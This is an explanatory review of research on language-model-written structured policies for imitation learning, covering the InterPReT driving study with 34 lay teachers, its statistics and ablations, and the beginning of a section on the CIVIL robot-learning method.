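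The heading term looks like a mistake. The prompt defines the car's heading as a compass direction, but a left-hand bend needs the same steering whether the car is facing north or south. Training can shrink the term's weight towards zero, but on a single track the heading indicates where the car is on the lap, so the weight could instead settle at a value that works on that track and fails on another. Causal confusion remains possible in a structured policy wherever the language model adds a link that should not exist.

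The table shows three instructions that participants typed and lines that GPT-5 mini wrote for them, slightly shortened.

| Instruction | Line of the program | What training can adjust |
|---|---|---|
| "Brake proportional to speed when a curve with red and white barrier is ahead" | `brake = w_brake * speed * barrier_strength` | How hard to brake |
| "At the corners try to slow down", "then drive at the previous speed" | `brake = relu(k_brake * (speed - target_speed))` | How hard to brake, and one target speed each for corners and straights |
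| "never leave the road" | `off_track = clamp((abs_x - half_width) / half_width, 0, 1)` | Where the edge lies, if the recordings include driving beyond it |

For the first instruction, the program calculates `barrier_strength` as the share of road tiles ahead that are marked as a sharp corner. If a quarter of the tiles are marked and the car is going at 0.8 of the top speed on the scale, the brake is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 times the weight. If none are marked, the brake is zero whatever the weight is. A dashboard light or other accidental cue can't affect the brake through this line, whereas a generic network would have to learn from the recordings to ignore the other inputs.

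GPT-5 mini also had to match the "red and white barrier" on the teacher's screen to an input named `border`, which the prompt describes only as a sign of a sharp corner. This worked because the agent received information about corners. Without it, the same sentence would have been useless, like the chat messages from teachers who could not see their learner's display.

Someone with technical knowledge therefore has to set up the task first. The prompt combines the layperson's sentences with a description of every input, the sign convention for left and right, the width of the track, the approximate length of the car and the grass beyond the edge. The policy also receives the road as a list of coordinates instead of camera images, so it does not have to recognize a road. For a physical robot, Zhu and colleagues expect to need separate software that detects objects or lane markings and turns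 them into named quantities.

The program can also fail to serve an instruction's purpose even when the code has no errors. Three participants asked in different words for the car to stay on the track, and GPT-5 mini wrote nearly the same variable for all three. One wanted the car to move over when it is on the edge "so as to not go off the track", but the variable stays at zero until the car's centre has crossed the edge, so it cannot prompt a correction before then. If the teacher never drove off the road, the variable is zero throughout the recordings, and any weight that applies only to it keeps its initial value.

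### The example in the prompt and the initial weights

Laypeople's instructions are much shorter than a policy. To show the language model how much to add, Zhu and colleagues put a complete example from a spacecraft-landing game in the prompt. It has six brief instructions, written as a layperson might write them, typos included, followed by the variables, the English description, the plan and the code. "Don't tilt the lander too much" becomes a limit on the target heading. An instruction to point towards the centre becomes a formula that also includes sideways speed, which the instruction does not mention. The example contains no driving advice that the language model could copy.

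Zhu uses this example only when instructions are sparse. With a detailed description from an expert, the language model works from the description alone.

The prompt also asks for sensible initial weights between −0.5 and 0.5. The sign of each weight matters, while its size is a rough guess. For example, if a variable should fall when another rises, its weight should start at a negative value such as −0.1.

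The reason is gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights in whichever direction reduces the error. Suppose the speed example has no brake and the target starts at 30. The recorded speeds of 40 and 50 are both above the target, so the ReLU turns both gaps into zero. The gas is therefore zero, and it stays zero if the target moves to 31. No small change makes a difference, so training cannot begin, even though a target of 60 would be a perfect solution.

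Generic networks are less prone to this because their units are interchangeable. Swapping two units along with their connections doesn't change the output, so every good solution has many equivalent versions, and training can reach a similar result from almost any random start. The named parts of a structured policy cannot be swapped this way because they have different roles, such as setting the target speed or the steering.

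### What happens after each change

*InterPReT* stores four things for each agent: the list of instructions, the set of demonstrations, the structure and the weights. Teachers can add or delete instructions and demonstrations at any time. If $I$ is the current list of instructions and $D$ the current set of demonstrations, the system calculates

$$\alpha = \text{LLM}(S + \text{example} + I) \qquad \hat{\Theta} = \text{Train}(\alpha, D)$$

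where $\alpha$ stands for the structure (the variables, operations and links), $S$ for the general part of the prompt and Train for behaviour cloning.

| The teacher's change | Structure | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Adds or deletes a demonstration | Stays the same | New fit to all current demonstrations |
| Adds or deletes an instruction | New program from the whole list of instructions | New fit to all current demonstrations |

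An extra demonstration cannot add a new link, even if it clearly shows that one is missing. When a teacher gives a new instruction, the language model writes a completely new program rather than making a small repair. If it fills in the unstated parts differently the second time, a sentence about braking can change how the car steers. Teachers would have trouble telling whether their sentence or the rewriting had caused a change in the driving.

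The two kinds of change also take different amounts of time. Training took about three minutes on an ordinary processor, and a query to the language model took another three to seven minutes. The queries for all participants cost less than five dollars in total.

### Results with expert teachers

The evidence that this approach works comes from the earlier paper, in which Zhu and colleagues tested it with detailed expert descriptions. They called the policies Knowledge Informed Models. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the structures without a worked example, and the teacher could not revise anything.

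The tests used two standard games. In Lunar Lander, the agent observes eight quantities, such as height, tilt and whether each leg is touching the ground. At every step it fires one of three engines or does nothing. The expert was a hand-written control program that comes with the game. It lands safely about 89% of the time, and the training data contained only its successful landings. In Car Racing, the agent controls steering, gas and brake on a new track each time. The expert was a researcher with long experience of the game, who recorded 200 drives without leaving the track.

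The Lunar Lander policy had 15 adjustable numbers. Gradient descent can't tune two of them, the limits on the target heading. For such numbers, the researchers tried a range of values, trained the other weights for each combination and kept the best result. The amount of training grows quickly, since three such numbers with ten values each require 1,000 rounds. *InterPReT* avoids the search by asking the language model for operations that work with gradient descent.

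With the same demonstrations, the structured policy's success rate in Lunar Lander was at least 20 percentage points higher than that of a generic network of similar size, and at least seven points higher than that of a network with 25 times as many weights. Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 20 sets of demonstrations for each amount of data, and all but one of the differences were statistically significant. In Car Racing, the structured policy drove well and consistently after only two demonstrations. The generic network, which had about 200 times as many weights, still did worse when both had more data. Zhu and colleagues report that as few as five demonstrations were enough across the two games.

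Part of the generic network's trouble in Car Racing was that it sometimes spun off the track. The car has rear-wheel drive and loses its grip if it steers hard while accelerating. The expert's drives showed this only indirectly, and they never showed how to recover from a spin. The written description, however, asked for the steering to shrink towards zero as the speed approached 1, the top of the scale. GPT-4o turned this into

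$$\text{steer} = w \times (\text{target heading} - \text{current heading}) \times (1 - \text{speed})$$

A car at speed 0.2 steers eight times as hard as a car at speed 0.9 for the same difference in heading. Training can change $w$ but cannot remove the last factor, so the rule holds even if there are too few demonstrations to learn it from.

To test robustness, Zhu and colleagues added random errors to the actions of policies trained on ten clean demonstrations. When the errors had a standard deviation of 0.2, on controls that run from −1 to 1, the structured policy kept about 65% of its reward and the generic network lost much more. In sample drives, the structured policy stayed near the centre line, as the expert had advised, while the generic network cut corners and at one point drove on the kerb. A car in the middle of the road can stray further before it reaches the grass, so this advice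 may contribute as much to the robustness as the small number of weights does.

Zhu and colleagues also changed parts of the method to see which mattered. All the trained policies in this table learned from ten demonstrations.

| Policy | Lunar Lander success rate | Car Racing reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's structure | 89.1% (±18.4) | 921.6 (±10.3) |
| A researcher's structure from the same description | 88.0% (±8.6) | 922.0 (±7.9) |
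| GPT-4o's structure with random initial weights | 70.2% (±39.0) | 824.4 (±79.9) |
| The expert | 89.0% | 913.5 (±10.9) |

The figures after ± are standard deviations, across ten trained models in Lunar Lander and across 100 tracks for a single model in Car Racing.

GPT-4o's program did about as well on average as the researcher's. The researcher had left out a constant term in the steering because a car should go straight by default, but GPT-4o had included one. Zhu and colleagues think details like this explain why the researcher's version gave slightly steadier results. At least one of the ten models must have landed safely in only about 60% of its attempts or fewer, because the average success rate was 89.1% with a standard deviation of 18.4, and no rate can exceed 100%.

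Random initial weights greatly reduced performance in Lunar Lander, and results varied so much that at least one of those models must have succeeded less than a quarter of the time. The Car Racing result is weaker evidence because it comes from one model. With extra time, that car still covered 99.9% of the track, so its main problem seems to have been that it was slow.

In Car Racing, the structured policy scored 921.6, slightly better than the 913.5 of the expert it learned from. The reward is $1000N - 0.1T$, where $N$ is the share of the track that the car covers and $T$ is the number of time steps it takes. If both covered the whole track, the policy took 784 steps, about 9% fewer than the expert's 865. Zhu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the structure filtering out the expert's mistakes.

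These experiments show how much structure can help under very good conditions. In Lunar Lander, the demonstrations came from a program, and the researchers wrote their description by looking at that program's strategy, so the language model was more or less reconstructing the strategy behind the demonstrations. The Car Racing description defined a corner, specified how the target speed should depend on four quantities and listed the inputs the policy could ignore. The generic network received all the inputs, so some of the advantage could come from choosing the right inputs rather than from the links between them. In *InterPReT*, the full method did better than a generic network with instruction-based features, which suggests that the links matter too. Laypeople's instructions in that study were about a tenth as long as the expert descriptions.

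### Why a small structure helps, and when it hurts

A policy with few weights cannot reproduce every detail of the recordings. If a driver's thumb slips once on a straight road, a network with thousands of weights can learn to repeat the slip in that situation. A formula with three weights uses the same weights on every straight, so one slip among hundreds of good moments barely changes them. This averaging can make a policy drive a little better than the person it copies, but it does not remove mistakes that the person makes every time.

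Fixed links also determine what the policy does in situations the recordings don't cover. The speed-keeping policy accelerates at 10, although the teacher only drove at 40 and 50, because its formula applies to every speed. A generic network could output almost anything at 10. How well this works depends on the formula. "Brake harder the faster you go" probably extends safely, but a linear steering rule may fail in a hairpin bend.

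The same rigidity does harm if a necessary link is missing. Suppose the driver slows down for wet patches as well as corners but mentions only corners. A generic network could learn about wet patches from enough examples, provided its inputs include them, but a structured policy without that link cannot. Extra demonstrations of wet patches will make the structured policy's cornering worse, because training will fit the extra braking to the wrong variable.

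The training errors that Zhu and colleagues report suggest this drawback. The structured policies typically ended with a mean squared error of around 0.02, while the generic network could reach 0.001. The square roots of these figures give typical control errors of about 0.14 and 0.03. What the structured policies failed to fit may have been mistakes that a good policy should ignore, or skill that the structure cannot express. Telling which requires driving the car. In the study with laypeople, the structured policies held up better on new tracks despite their looser fit.

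A wrong link is harder to notice than a missing one. In pilot tests, a link that was supposed to steady the car ended up with the wrong sign after training and made it wobble more. Zhu says such problems arise because the language model first writes the structure from the instructions alone, and nothing checks that the instructions and demonstrations agree. Zhu proposes feeding the trained agent's behaviour back to the language model, and also suggests letting a teacher mark a demonstration as an example of one instruction, so that training would change only the relevant part of the policy. For example, a teacher who steers badly could demonstrate braking without also teaching the agent to steer badly.

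Better language models will make fewer coding mistakes, and the models of late 2026 are far stronger than GPT-4o. But they still cannot account for the wet patches if the teacher does not mention them.

### Skills that resist description

The approach requires knowledge that someone can put into words. Zhu and colleagues expect this to be easy in established settings such as assembly lines and aircraft controls, where people have already worked out procedures. Moving politely through a crowd is much harder to describe. Most people do it well but could not say how close they pass to a stranger or how they know someone is about to turn. Walking on four legs is hard to describe for a different reason, because human teachers have never done it.

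Demonstrations can convey some of this tacit skill, but only if the policy has variables for the cues involved. If the teacher cannot name the cue in a stranger's posture, the language model may not create a variable for it, and without that variable, training cannot learn a weight for the cue. For such skills, a generic network with plenty of data may be better. A compromise would be to use a structured policy for the parts that people can explain and a generic network for the rest, though neither paper tests this.

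Teachers may also leave out things they could easily explain. Zhu and colleagues note that experts find it hard to give complete instructions in one go, so they made the later system interactive.

### Policies without memory

The policies in *InterPReT* calculate their actions from the current observation alone. This is usually enough for driving, where the next action depends mostly on the car's speed and the road ahead. But many everyday tasks need memory. For example, a robot that has to salt a soup once must remember whether it has already done so, because the soup may look the same either way.

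This limit affected one participant's instruction to slow down at corners and "then drive at the previous speed", because the agent would have to remember that speed. GPT-5 mini replaced it with a fixed target speed for straight roads, which training could adjust. The two behaviors may look identical on a simple track, but if the car entered one corner at 50 and another at 80, the policy would aim for the same speed after both.

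The program in *InterPReT* has no memory because the prompt allows it only two inputs, the road ahead and the car's current state. Zhu attributes the lack of memory to PyTorch models in general, and adds that they are unsuitable for search and more advanced logic. However, PyTorch can express networks with memory. Later versions could probably relax the prompt's restriction, but the language model would then have to get a more complicated structure right.

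Zhu also warns about numerical problems in long chains of calculation, such as working out the position of a robot's hand from the angles of many joints. PyTorch is built for large, regular calculations and handles small, irregular ones less efficiently, so structured policies may be too slow for tasks that need very frequent adjustments. Zhu advises extra caution before using a generated policy where safety is critical.

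### When the teacher asks for more than they can show

The speed example shows why a teacher who says "go fast" but drives slowly usually gets a slow agent. Suppose the language model translates "go fast" into a target of 90. The teacher's driving fits a target of 60 perfectly, so training lowers the target to 60, and the policy then uses 60 as the value for "fast". For the same reason, Zhu and colleagues say that their agent cannot follow an instruction such as "go faster than my demonstrations".

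This is a serious restriction for laypeople, who can often describe better driving than they can demonstrate. The 9% gain over the expert in Car Racing is consistent with this restriction, because it came from averaging out occasional mistakes. If a driver is slow on every lap, averaging won't produce faster driving.

However, the limit depends on how the language model writes the program. When one participant typed "Accelerate to maximum speed if the road is straight", GPT-5 mini fixed the target speed for straights at 1, the maximum. Training could change how strongly the car accelerated towards that speed but could not lower it, so in this case the instruction could make the agent drive faster than its teacher.

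The speed example shows what fixing the target does. With the target held at 90, the weight that best fits the two recorded moments is

$$w = \frac{0.2 \times 50 + 0.1 \times 40}{50^2 + 40^2} \approx 0.0034$$

The policy now gives 0.17 gas at speed 40 and 0.14 at speed 50, so it copies the teacher less closely. At 60, where the teacher would have stopped accelerating, it still gives 0.10, and the agent keeps speeding up. The agent is faster than its teacher, as instructed, but no demonstration shows how it should steer at 80 or whether it can stay on the road at that speed.

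Zhu and colleagues suggest using reinforcement learning, in which the agent would practise by trial and error and keep the changes that improve its results. Zhu would let practice change only the part of the policy that the new instruction concerns. If the teacher said "go faster than my demonstrations", for example, the target speeds could change while the steering stayed as demonstrated. This requires a measure of success and a safe place to practise, which are available in a racing game but often not in a kitchen.

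## The driving study: 34 people teach a racing agent

A researcher wrote many paragraphs of expert description for the first structured policies. To test whether a few sentences from ordinary people also help, Zhu and colleagues had 34 people teach an agent to drive in Car Racing. Half used *InterPReT*, giving instructions as well as demonstrations, and the other half taught a generic neural network by demonstration alone. On the track used for teaching, the two groups' agents were about equally fast, but the instruction group had recorded much less driving and its agents drove better on new tracks.

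Most people know how to drive, but few can drive this car well. Gymnasium's *Car Racing*, the game's official description, warns players not to accelerate and turn at the same time. Zhu and colleagues chose the task because of this contrast, which resembles many real situations where a person understands a job but demonstrates it clumsily. The task also suits the method, because the participants' advice was probably better than their demonstrations.

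### Recruitment, practice and teaching

Zhu and colleagues recruited 39 people through flyers and a pool of research volunteers. Four dropped out for personal reasons or because of technical problems unrelated to the agents. The researchers excluded one more, whose agent scored 7.3, just over three standard deviations below the average of 49.3. The exclusion seems reasonable, since a policy that always steers left scores 7.7, but the paper doesn't report which group that person was in.

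The remaining 19 women and 15 men were between 18 and 44 years old, and 29 of them reported "minimal or no experience in developing AI algorithms". Participants had to be able to operate a gamepad with both hands. Four people in the demonstration-only group played video games at least every other day, while nobody in the instruction group did. This might have given the demonstration-only group better drivers. But frequent players may also drive closer to the limit, which would leave an agent that copies them less room for error, so it is unclear which group benefited.

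Everyone first practised on random tracks. To pass a lap, they had to cover 90% of the track at an average speed of at least 42. They moved on after passing three laps in a row or making 20 attempts, which took about four minutes on average.

Participants then taught the agent on a single track. They could choose the car's position, direction and speed before each demonstration or test. Some could not reliably finish a lap, so they demonstrated the track in separate pieces. Others could place the car at an awkward angle and show how to recover, which ordinary laps leave out. Participants could record, type, train and test as much as they liked, but had to test the agent at least four times before stopping.

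Participants received $15 plus a bonus of up to $5, which depended on how fast their final agent drove from a standing start at an undisclosed point on the same track. Average pay was $18 in both groups. Participants had no financial reason to prepare their agents for the new tracks used in later tests.

The groups' tools differed in several ways:

| | Instruction group | Demonstration-only group |
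|---|---|---|
| What the teacher gives | Demonstrations and typed instructions | Demonstrations |
| Policy | Structured, written by GPT-5 mini | Generic network with 58 inputs |
| Initial weights | Chosen by GPT-5 mini | Random |
| Feedback | Test drives and an English summary of the agent's strategy | Test drives |

Both kinds of policy went through the same training: 800 rounds, each with 512 recorded moments picked from the teacher's demonstrations.

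The participants' words are therefore only one of the differences between the two methods the study compares. GPT-5 mini also contributed knowledge of driving, and the researchers contributed some of theirs. Their prompt described eight stretches of road ahead with seven numbers each, and told the language model that it could ignore three of the seven. The generic network's 58 inputs match all seven numbers for each stretch plus the car's speed and heading (8 × 7 + 2 = 58). If those are its inputs, the network had to learn from the driving alone that some of them were unimportant.

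### A score that mixes speed with reliability

Instead of the game's usual reward, Zhu and colleagues used an average speed, which they thought laypeople would find more intuitive:

$$\text{speed} = \frac{n}{\min(t,\ 40)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tiles the car has covered when its run ends, out of a total that the paper gives as 1,000, and $t$ is the number of seconds it takes to finish the track. A run ends after 40 seconds (1,000 time steps) if the car has not finished.

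An agent that completes the track in 20 seconds scores 1,000/20 = 50. One that gets stuck on the grass after 600 tiles scores 600/40 = 15, however fast it was going before. Agents that finish within the limit score at least 25, and all others score less.

As a result, the same difference in average score can come from driving faster or from finishing more often. For an agent that always finishes, a gain of 8 points might mean cutting its lap time from 23.8 seconds to 20. An agent that scores 50 when it finishes and 15 when it gets stuck could gain 8 points by finishing about 23 percentage points more often, without driving any faster. A user would care which of these had happened, but the reported averages don't show it.

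The scale is puzzling. Taken literally, a score of 50 means a lap in 500 time steps, but the experienced researcher in Zhu and colleagues' earlier paper needed about 865, and Gymnasium's example of a good run takes 732. A different track or a moving start could explain some of the gap, but laypeople's agents are unlikely to have been that much faster than an expert. The scores are safest to use only for comparing agents within this study.

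### The same speed from less driving

For the basic comparison, each agent started in the middle of the familiar track at a speed of 40. The table gives the averages for each group of 17 people. The intervals in the last column are calculated from the standard deviations that Zhu and colleagues report.

| | Instructions and demonstrations | Demonstrations only | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
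| Final speed | 51.5 | 49.6 | 1.9 (−6.3 to 10.1) |
| Recorded driving, in time steps | 5,455 | 9,699 | −4,245 (−7,780 to −710) |
| Session length, in minutes | 35.9 | 28.5 | 7.4 (−1.8 to 16.6) |

The figures in the second row are almost certainly time steps. The paper calls them the "number of demonstrations", but nobody can record more than 5,000 demonstrations in half an hour. At 25 steps a second, the rate implied by 1,000 steps in 40 seconds, the instruction group recorded about 3.6 minutes of driving and the demonstration-only group about 6.5 minutes.

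That is a statistically significant reduction of 44% (p = 0.020), but its size is uncertain because the interval runs from about half a minute to more than five minutes of driving.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that *InterPReT* needs fewer demonstrations to reach a similar performance. People who used it did give fewer, but this is weaker evidence than a measurement of how many they needed. Participants decided when to stop, and some in the demonstration-only group may have continued long after extra laps had stopped helping. When the agent drove badly, people in the instruction group could also type a sentence instead of recording another lap. The researchers could measure how much data each method needs by training both kinds of policy on the first minute of each person's driving, then on the first two minutes, and so on. The earlier experiments with expert teachers did vary the amount of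 data in this way.

The instruction group also did not save time. Their sessions lasted 7.4 minutes longer on average, although a difference of this size could be due to chance (p = 0.110). They saved less than three minutes of driving, while each request to the language model took three to seven minutes, so waiting for two new policies could account for all the extra time. Faster language models would shorten the wait. For now, needing fewer demonstrations matters most where they are tiring or expensive, as they often are with a physical robot, and less in a game where another lap takes half a minute.

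The comparison of driving data assumes that the two groups' agents were equally good. The difference in speed was not significant (p = 0.641), but a small study can easily miss a real difference. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen bound in either direction. With a bound of 9 points, the agents were statistically equivalent (p = 0.044).

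Nine points is a wide bound, larger than the advantage of about 8 points that Zhu and colleagues report for *InterPReT* on new tracks and treat as a success. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting the bounds in advance, based on the smallest difference worth caring about. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, a more recent guide, adds that researchers should state and justify their choice. Zhu and colleagues give no reason for choosing 9, and their figures suggest that the test would not have shown equivalence with any bound below about 8.7. The groups' final speeds look similar, but the instruction group's agents could have been as much as 10 points faster or 6 points slower.

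### New tracks, odd starts and noise

Each participant's final agent then drove 518 more runs without its teacher. It drove each of ten new tracks from 47 starting situations that differed in the car's speed, direction and position. It also drove the familiar track from 46 unusual starts, and two more times with random errors added to its controls, each at a different error level.

The 34 agents completed more than 17,000 runs in all, but these are not 17,000 independent pieces of evidence. If one careful driver produces a good agent, it may do well in all 518 of its runs, which reveals a lot about that driver's agent and little about the teaching method. Some tracks are also harder than others. Zhu and colleagues used a mixed-effects model to account for both:

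$$\text{speed} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A + \beta_2 C + \beta_3 (A \times C) + u_p + v_t + \varepsilon$$

$A$ is 1 for *InterPReT* and 0 for the generic network, and $C$ is the test condition: new tracks, unusual starts or noise. The term $u_p$ raises or lowers all runs of one person's agent, $v_t$ does the same for all runs on one track, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining variation. New tracks are the reference condition, so $\beta_1$ is *InterPReT*'s advantage there, and the interaction $\beta_3$ is how much that advantage changes in another condition. With noise, for example, it increases by 2.9 points, from 8.1 to 11.0.

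| Test | Advantage of *InterPReT* | 95% interval | p, corrected for three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tracks | 8.1 | 1.8 to 14.4 | 0.034 |
| Familiar track, unusual starts | 8.5 | 0.9 to 16.0 | 0.040 |
| Familiar track, noise | 11.0 | 1.6 to 20.4 | 0.042 |

*InterPReT* did better in every condition, but all the intervals come close to zero at the lower end. The largest advantage is also the least precise, since it rests on only two runs per agent. (One of the corrected p-values is slightly wrong. The correction cannot give unusual starts a lower value than noise, because their uncorrected value was higher. It should be 0.042.)

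The p-values are also somewhat too low for a study of this size. Zhu and colleagues calculated them with a normal approximation. *A beginner’s guide for calculating eGFR slope using linear mixed-effects model*, a statistics tutorial that uses kidney data, cautions that this approximation can produce too many false positives in small samples and recommends methods that adjust for it. A rough adjustment, using a t-distribution with 32 degrees of freedom for the 34 people, raises the corrected values to about 0.048 for new tracks and 0.055 for the other two conditions. The estimated advantages stay the same, but a reader using the 0.05 threshold would then accept only the result for new tracks.

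The three results come from the same 34 agents, so they support each other less strongly than results from three separate studies would. If the instruction group had better teachers, its agents would probably look better in all three tests. Including the excluded participant could also change the results, because one more agent that barely drives would lower its group's average by roughly one or two points. If that person was in the instruction group, the drop might be enough to bring the interval for new tracks down to zero. If they were in the other group, it would have made *InterPReT*'s advantage larger.

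The average gap was 1.9 points in the basic comparison and 8 to 11 in the harder tests, which may mean that instructions make little difference in familiar conditions and a big one elsewhere. But the basic comparison was not part of the mixed-effects model, and its interval includes a gap of 8, so *InterPReT*'s agents might have been moderately better everywhere. There is still good reason to expect a larger benefit on new tracks, because a rule such as "slow down for corners" applies to any track, while a generic network can do well on a familiar track by learning its particular sequence of bends. The noise tests with expert teachers also suggest a larger benefit in harder conditions. The robustness result is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

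### How easy the system was to use

Zhu and colleagues checked whether putting advice into words made teaching more of a burden. They used the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire with ten statements about how easy and pleasant a system is to use. The average score was nearly the same in both groups, at 27.77 with instructions and 27.82 without.

On the questionnaire's usual scale from 0 to 100, a score of 28 would be terrible. The researchers may have left out the last step of the scoring, which multiplies a total out of 40 by 2.5. In that case the scores correspond to ordinary ones of about 69 and 70. Worse, they may have added up the raw answers. Half the statements are positive and half are negative, so high answers to one half would largely offset low answers to the other, and almost any system would score around 30. The paper doesn't specify the scale, and the answers varied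 unusually little between people, so the scores may be less informative about usability than they seem.

Zhu and colleagues report a test confirming that the usability of *InterPReT* is "not worse" than that of demonstrations alone (one-sided p = 0.0235). Such a test needs a margin, the largest loss of usability that would still count as unimportant, but the paper does not state one. The p-value implies a margin of about 2.1 points. But 0.0235 is also the area under the standard normal curve between zero and 0.059, the reported test statistic. This may be a coincidence, or someone may have looked up the wrong value.

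Based on the reported averages and standard deviations, the confidence interval for the difference in scores runs from 2.1 points lower to 2.0 points higher for *InterPReT*. If the total was out of 40, this rules out a loss of more than about 5 points on the usual 100-point scale. People do not seem to have minded typing instructions, at least for half an hour and for a task as familiar as driving.

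### What people typed

Participants typed an average of 55 tokens each in total, or roughly 40 words. Tokens are the words and parts of words that language models process.

Some instructions were as short as "Stay within the grey track". Others addressed the agent directly, as in "speed up to go as fast as you can", or described the car from outside, as in "Keep the car straight on a straight road". One person typed "Turn a corner", apparently with a word missing. Another wrote several sentences, telling the agent to "prioritize the middle of the road rather than the inside of the bend" because grass surrounds the track.

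The longer instruction contains knowledge that would be hard to get from a few laps. Racing drivers often take the inside of a bend because it is shorter, so a demonstration of a wide turn could look like a mistake. From the instruction, the agent can learn that the wide turn is deliberate and trades a little speed for safety. The agent could learn everything in "Turn a corner" from any lap.

A few instructions, such as staying on the road and slowing down at turns, came up repeatedly, but most appeared only once. Zhu also used a separate language model to map the sentences by similarity of meaning and found no clear clusters. A system that recognized only a fixed list of commands would therefore have missed much of what people said.

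GPT-5 mini often reduced this variety to the same few quantities. One example is the variable for how far the car has left the track, which served "never leave the road", a request to stay on the "black race track" and the request to move over at the edge. Suppose that the edge is 0.2 units from the centre line and the car is 0.25 units away. The programs for the first two participants calculate

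$$\frac{0.25 - 0.2}{0.2} = 0.25$$

and the third leaves out the division, which gives 0.05. A weight can compensate for this difference in scale during training. The first two programs also stop increasing when the variable reaches 1, at twice the distance from the centre to the edge, while the third has no limit. Colour didn't cause any trouble, even though one person called the track black and another called it grey. The agent has no information about colour, and GPT-5 mini translated both descriptions into distance from the centre.

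Zhu and colleagues take these examples as evidence that the system handles differences in wording. The examples do show that it can, but the researchers selected them, and the paper does not report how often the generated programs failed to do what was asked. The program for the request to move over at the edge, for example, reacts too late. A fairer test would have independent readers compare every instruction with the program it produced, including instructions from participants whose agents drove badly.

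The language model, GPT-5 mini, received the 40 words along with the researchers' much longer description of the task. It could have written a plausible driving policy from that description alone, so the researchers needed a way to check whether the participants' words made any difference.

### Testing the parts separately

Zhu and colleagues tried to answer this with two ablations, versions of a system with one part removed. They trained new agents on the existing data from the 17 people in the instruction group.

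For the version without instructions, GPT-5 mini wrote a structured policy from the researchers' prompt alone, and training then fitted the policy's weights to each participant's demonstrations. For the version without structure, GPT-5 mini used each participant's instructions to write code that calculates useful quantities, such as the distance from the edge. A generic network took these quantities as input and could combine them in any way.

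The full system did better than both other versions on new tracks, from unusual starts and with noise. Corrected p-values were below 0.001 in five of the six comparisons and 0.026 in the sixth, against the policy without instructions in the noise test. Zhu and colleagues think the policy without instructions failed because the language model's assumptions about driving did not match how people drove. For example, GPT-5 mini may write a policy that slows down for every bend, which cannot fit someone who only brakes for sharp ones. They attribute the generic network's failure to participants' incomplete instructions, which gave it an incomplete set of quantities that it could not use efficiently.

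These are the most direct results on whether the instructions mattered, and they point clearly in one direction. But participants produced the data while teaching the full system. They watched its test drives, recorded new demonstrations where it failed, changed their instructions and stopped when they were satisfied. If a participant's agent kept leaving the track at a hairpin bend, for example, the participant would demonstrate the hairpin again. The version without instructions might handle the hairpin well but drift on straight roads, and nobody would have recorded a demonstration to correct that.

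Researchers have run into a similar problem in active learning, where a model selects the examples that a person should label next. *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (2018) trained one model on data collected with another and compared the result with training on randomly chosen data. According to *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023), a model can learn less from examples selected by a different type of model than from a random selection. The parallel is loose because a person selected the demonstrations in the driving study, but that person was also responding to one model's mistakes.

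The reused data put the generic network at a further disadvantage. People who taught such a network directly recorded 9,699 time steps on average, while the ablation gave it only the 5,455 steps that people had recorded for a structured policy. Some of its poor performance may therefore reflect a shortage of data. A participant teaching that version would have seen it perform poorly and could have driven a few more laps.

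The policy without instructions has a different problem. Zhu and colleagues describe it as a single structure, apparently shared by all 17 participants. Language models give different answers to the same prompt, so this structure may have been worse than usual by chance. In the full system, each participant had their own structure and could reject a bad one by changing the instructions and trying again. Generating and testing, say, twenty structures without instructions would show how much of the gap came from chance. It would also separate the effect of the instructions' content from the benefit of having someone choose among several attempts.

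Zhu and colleagues could add a missing comparison by training the original generic network, without any instructions, on the instruction group's demonstrations. At about three minutes per network, training all 17 would take less than an hour. They could also train the policy without instructions on the demonstration-only group's driving. If it beat the generic network on data that people had recorded while teaching the generic network, the case for structure would be much stronger. The experiments with expert teachers already support that case, since both kinds of policy learned from the same demonstrations, which nobody had adapted to either kind.

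Retraining cannot show how people would have taught the other versions. That would require new participants, with one group teaching a structured policy without instructions and another teaching a generic network with instruction-based quantities. The ablations show only that, for demonstrations people recorded while using *InterPReT*, a policy built from their own instructions learned more than either alternative.

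## Using words and markers to show the agent what matters

The agent in the driving study received the road as a list of named numbers, so a sentence about corners could become a line of code. A robot that works from a camera instead receives images, and a colour image of 200 by 200 pixels contains 120,000 numbers, none of which is the position of a cup. In *CIVIL*, Dai and colleagues at Virginia Tech use the teacher's words to select the parts of the image the robot should learn from. Teachers also stick small markers on the objects that matter. After training, the robot needs neither the words nor the markers.

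### From spoken words to a blacked-out image

The teacher first attaches the markers. In the robot experiments, these were 2 cm cubes with a printed black-and-white pattern on five faces and reusable adhesive on the sixth. The pattern lets the robot use its camera to work out where a marker is and which way it faces. The teacher then moves the robot with a joystick while saying things like "pick up the coffee cup" or "look at the light on the coffee machine". A marker can give the position of the coffee machine but not whether its light is on, so the teacher uses words to point out details like this.

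The system then processes the recording in four steps:

1. A speech recognition model turns the teacher's words into text.
2. DEVA, a model that finds objects in video from a description, draws a box around each object the teacher mentioned. Objects next to a marker also get a box.
3. The system sets every pixel outside the boxes to zero, which leaves the cup and the coffee machine on a black background.
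4. It paints over the markers in the images so that the policy cannot come to depend on them. The measured marker positions stay in the data.

This system uses less of the teacher's language than *InterPReT* does. It uses only the words "coffee cup" from the sentence "pick up the coffee cup", and the robot learns from the demonstration how to pick it up. If a teacher says "place carefully under", the system ignores "carefully", which Dai and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

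### Two rounds of training

In the first round, a network $f$ turns each masked image into a short list of numbers, called features. The explicit features have to match the marker positions. The implicit features can represent anything else that helps to predict the teacher's actions, such as the state of a light. The policy $\pi$ receives the features from the last few moments, along with the robot's joint angles and the state of its gripper. Training minimizes the sum of two losses, slightly simplified here:

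$$L_{\text{policy}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(u \mid x, f(x,y'))\right] \qquad L_{\text{explicit}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log h(b \mid f_{\text{explicit}}(x,y'))\right]$$

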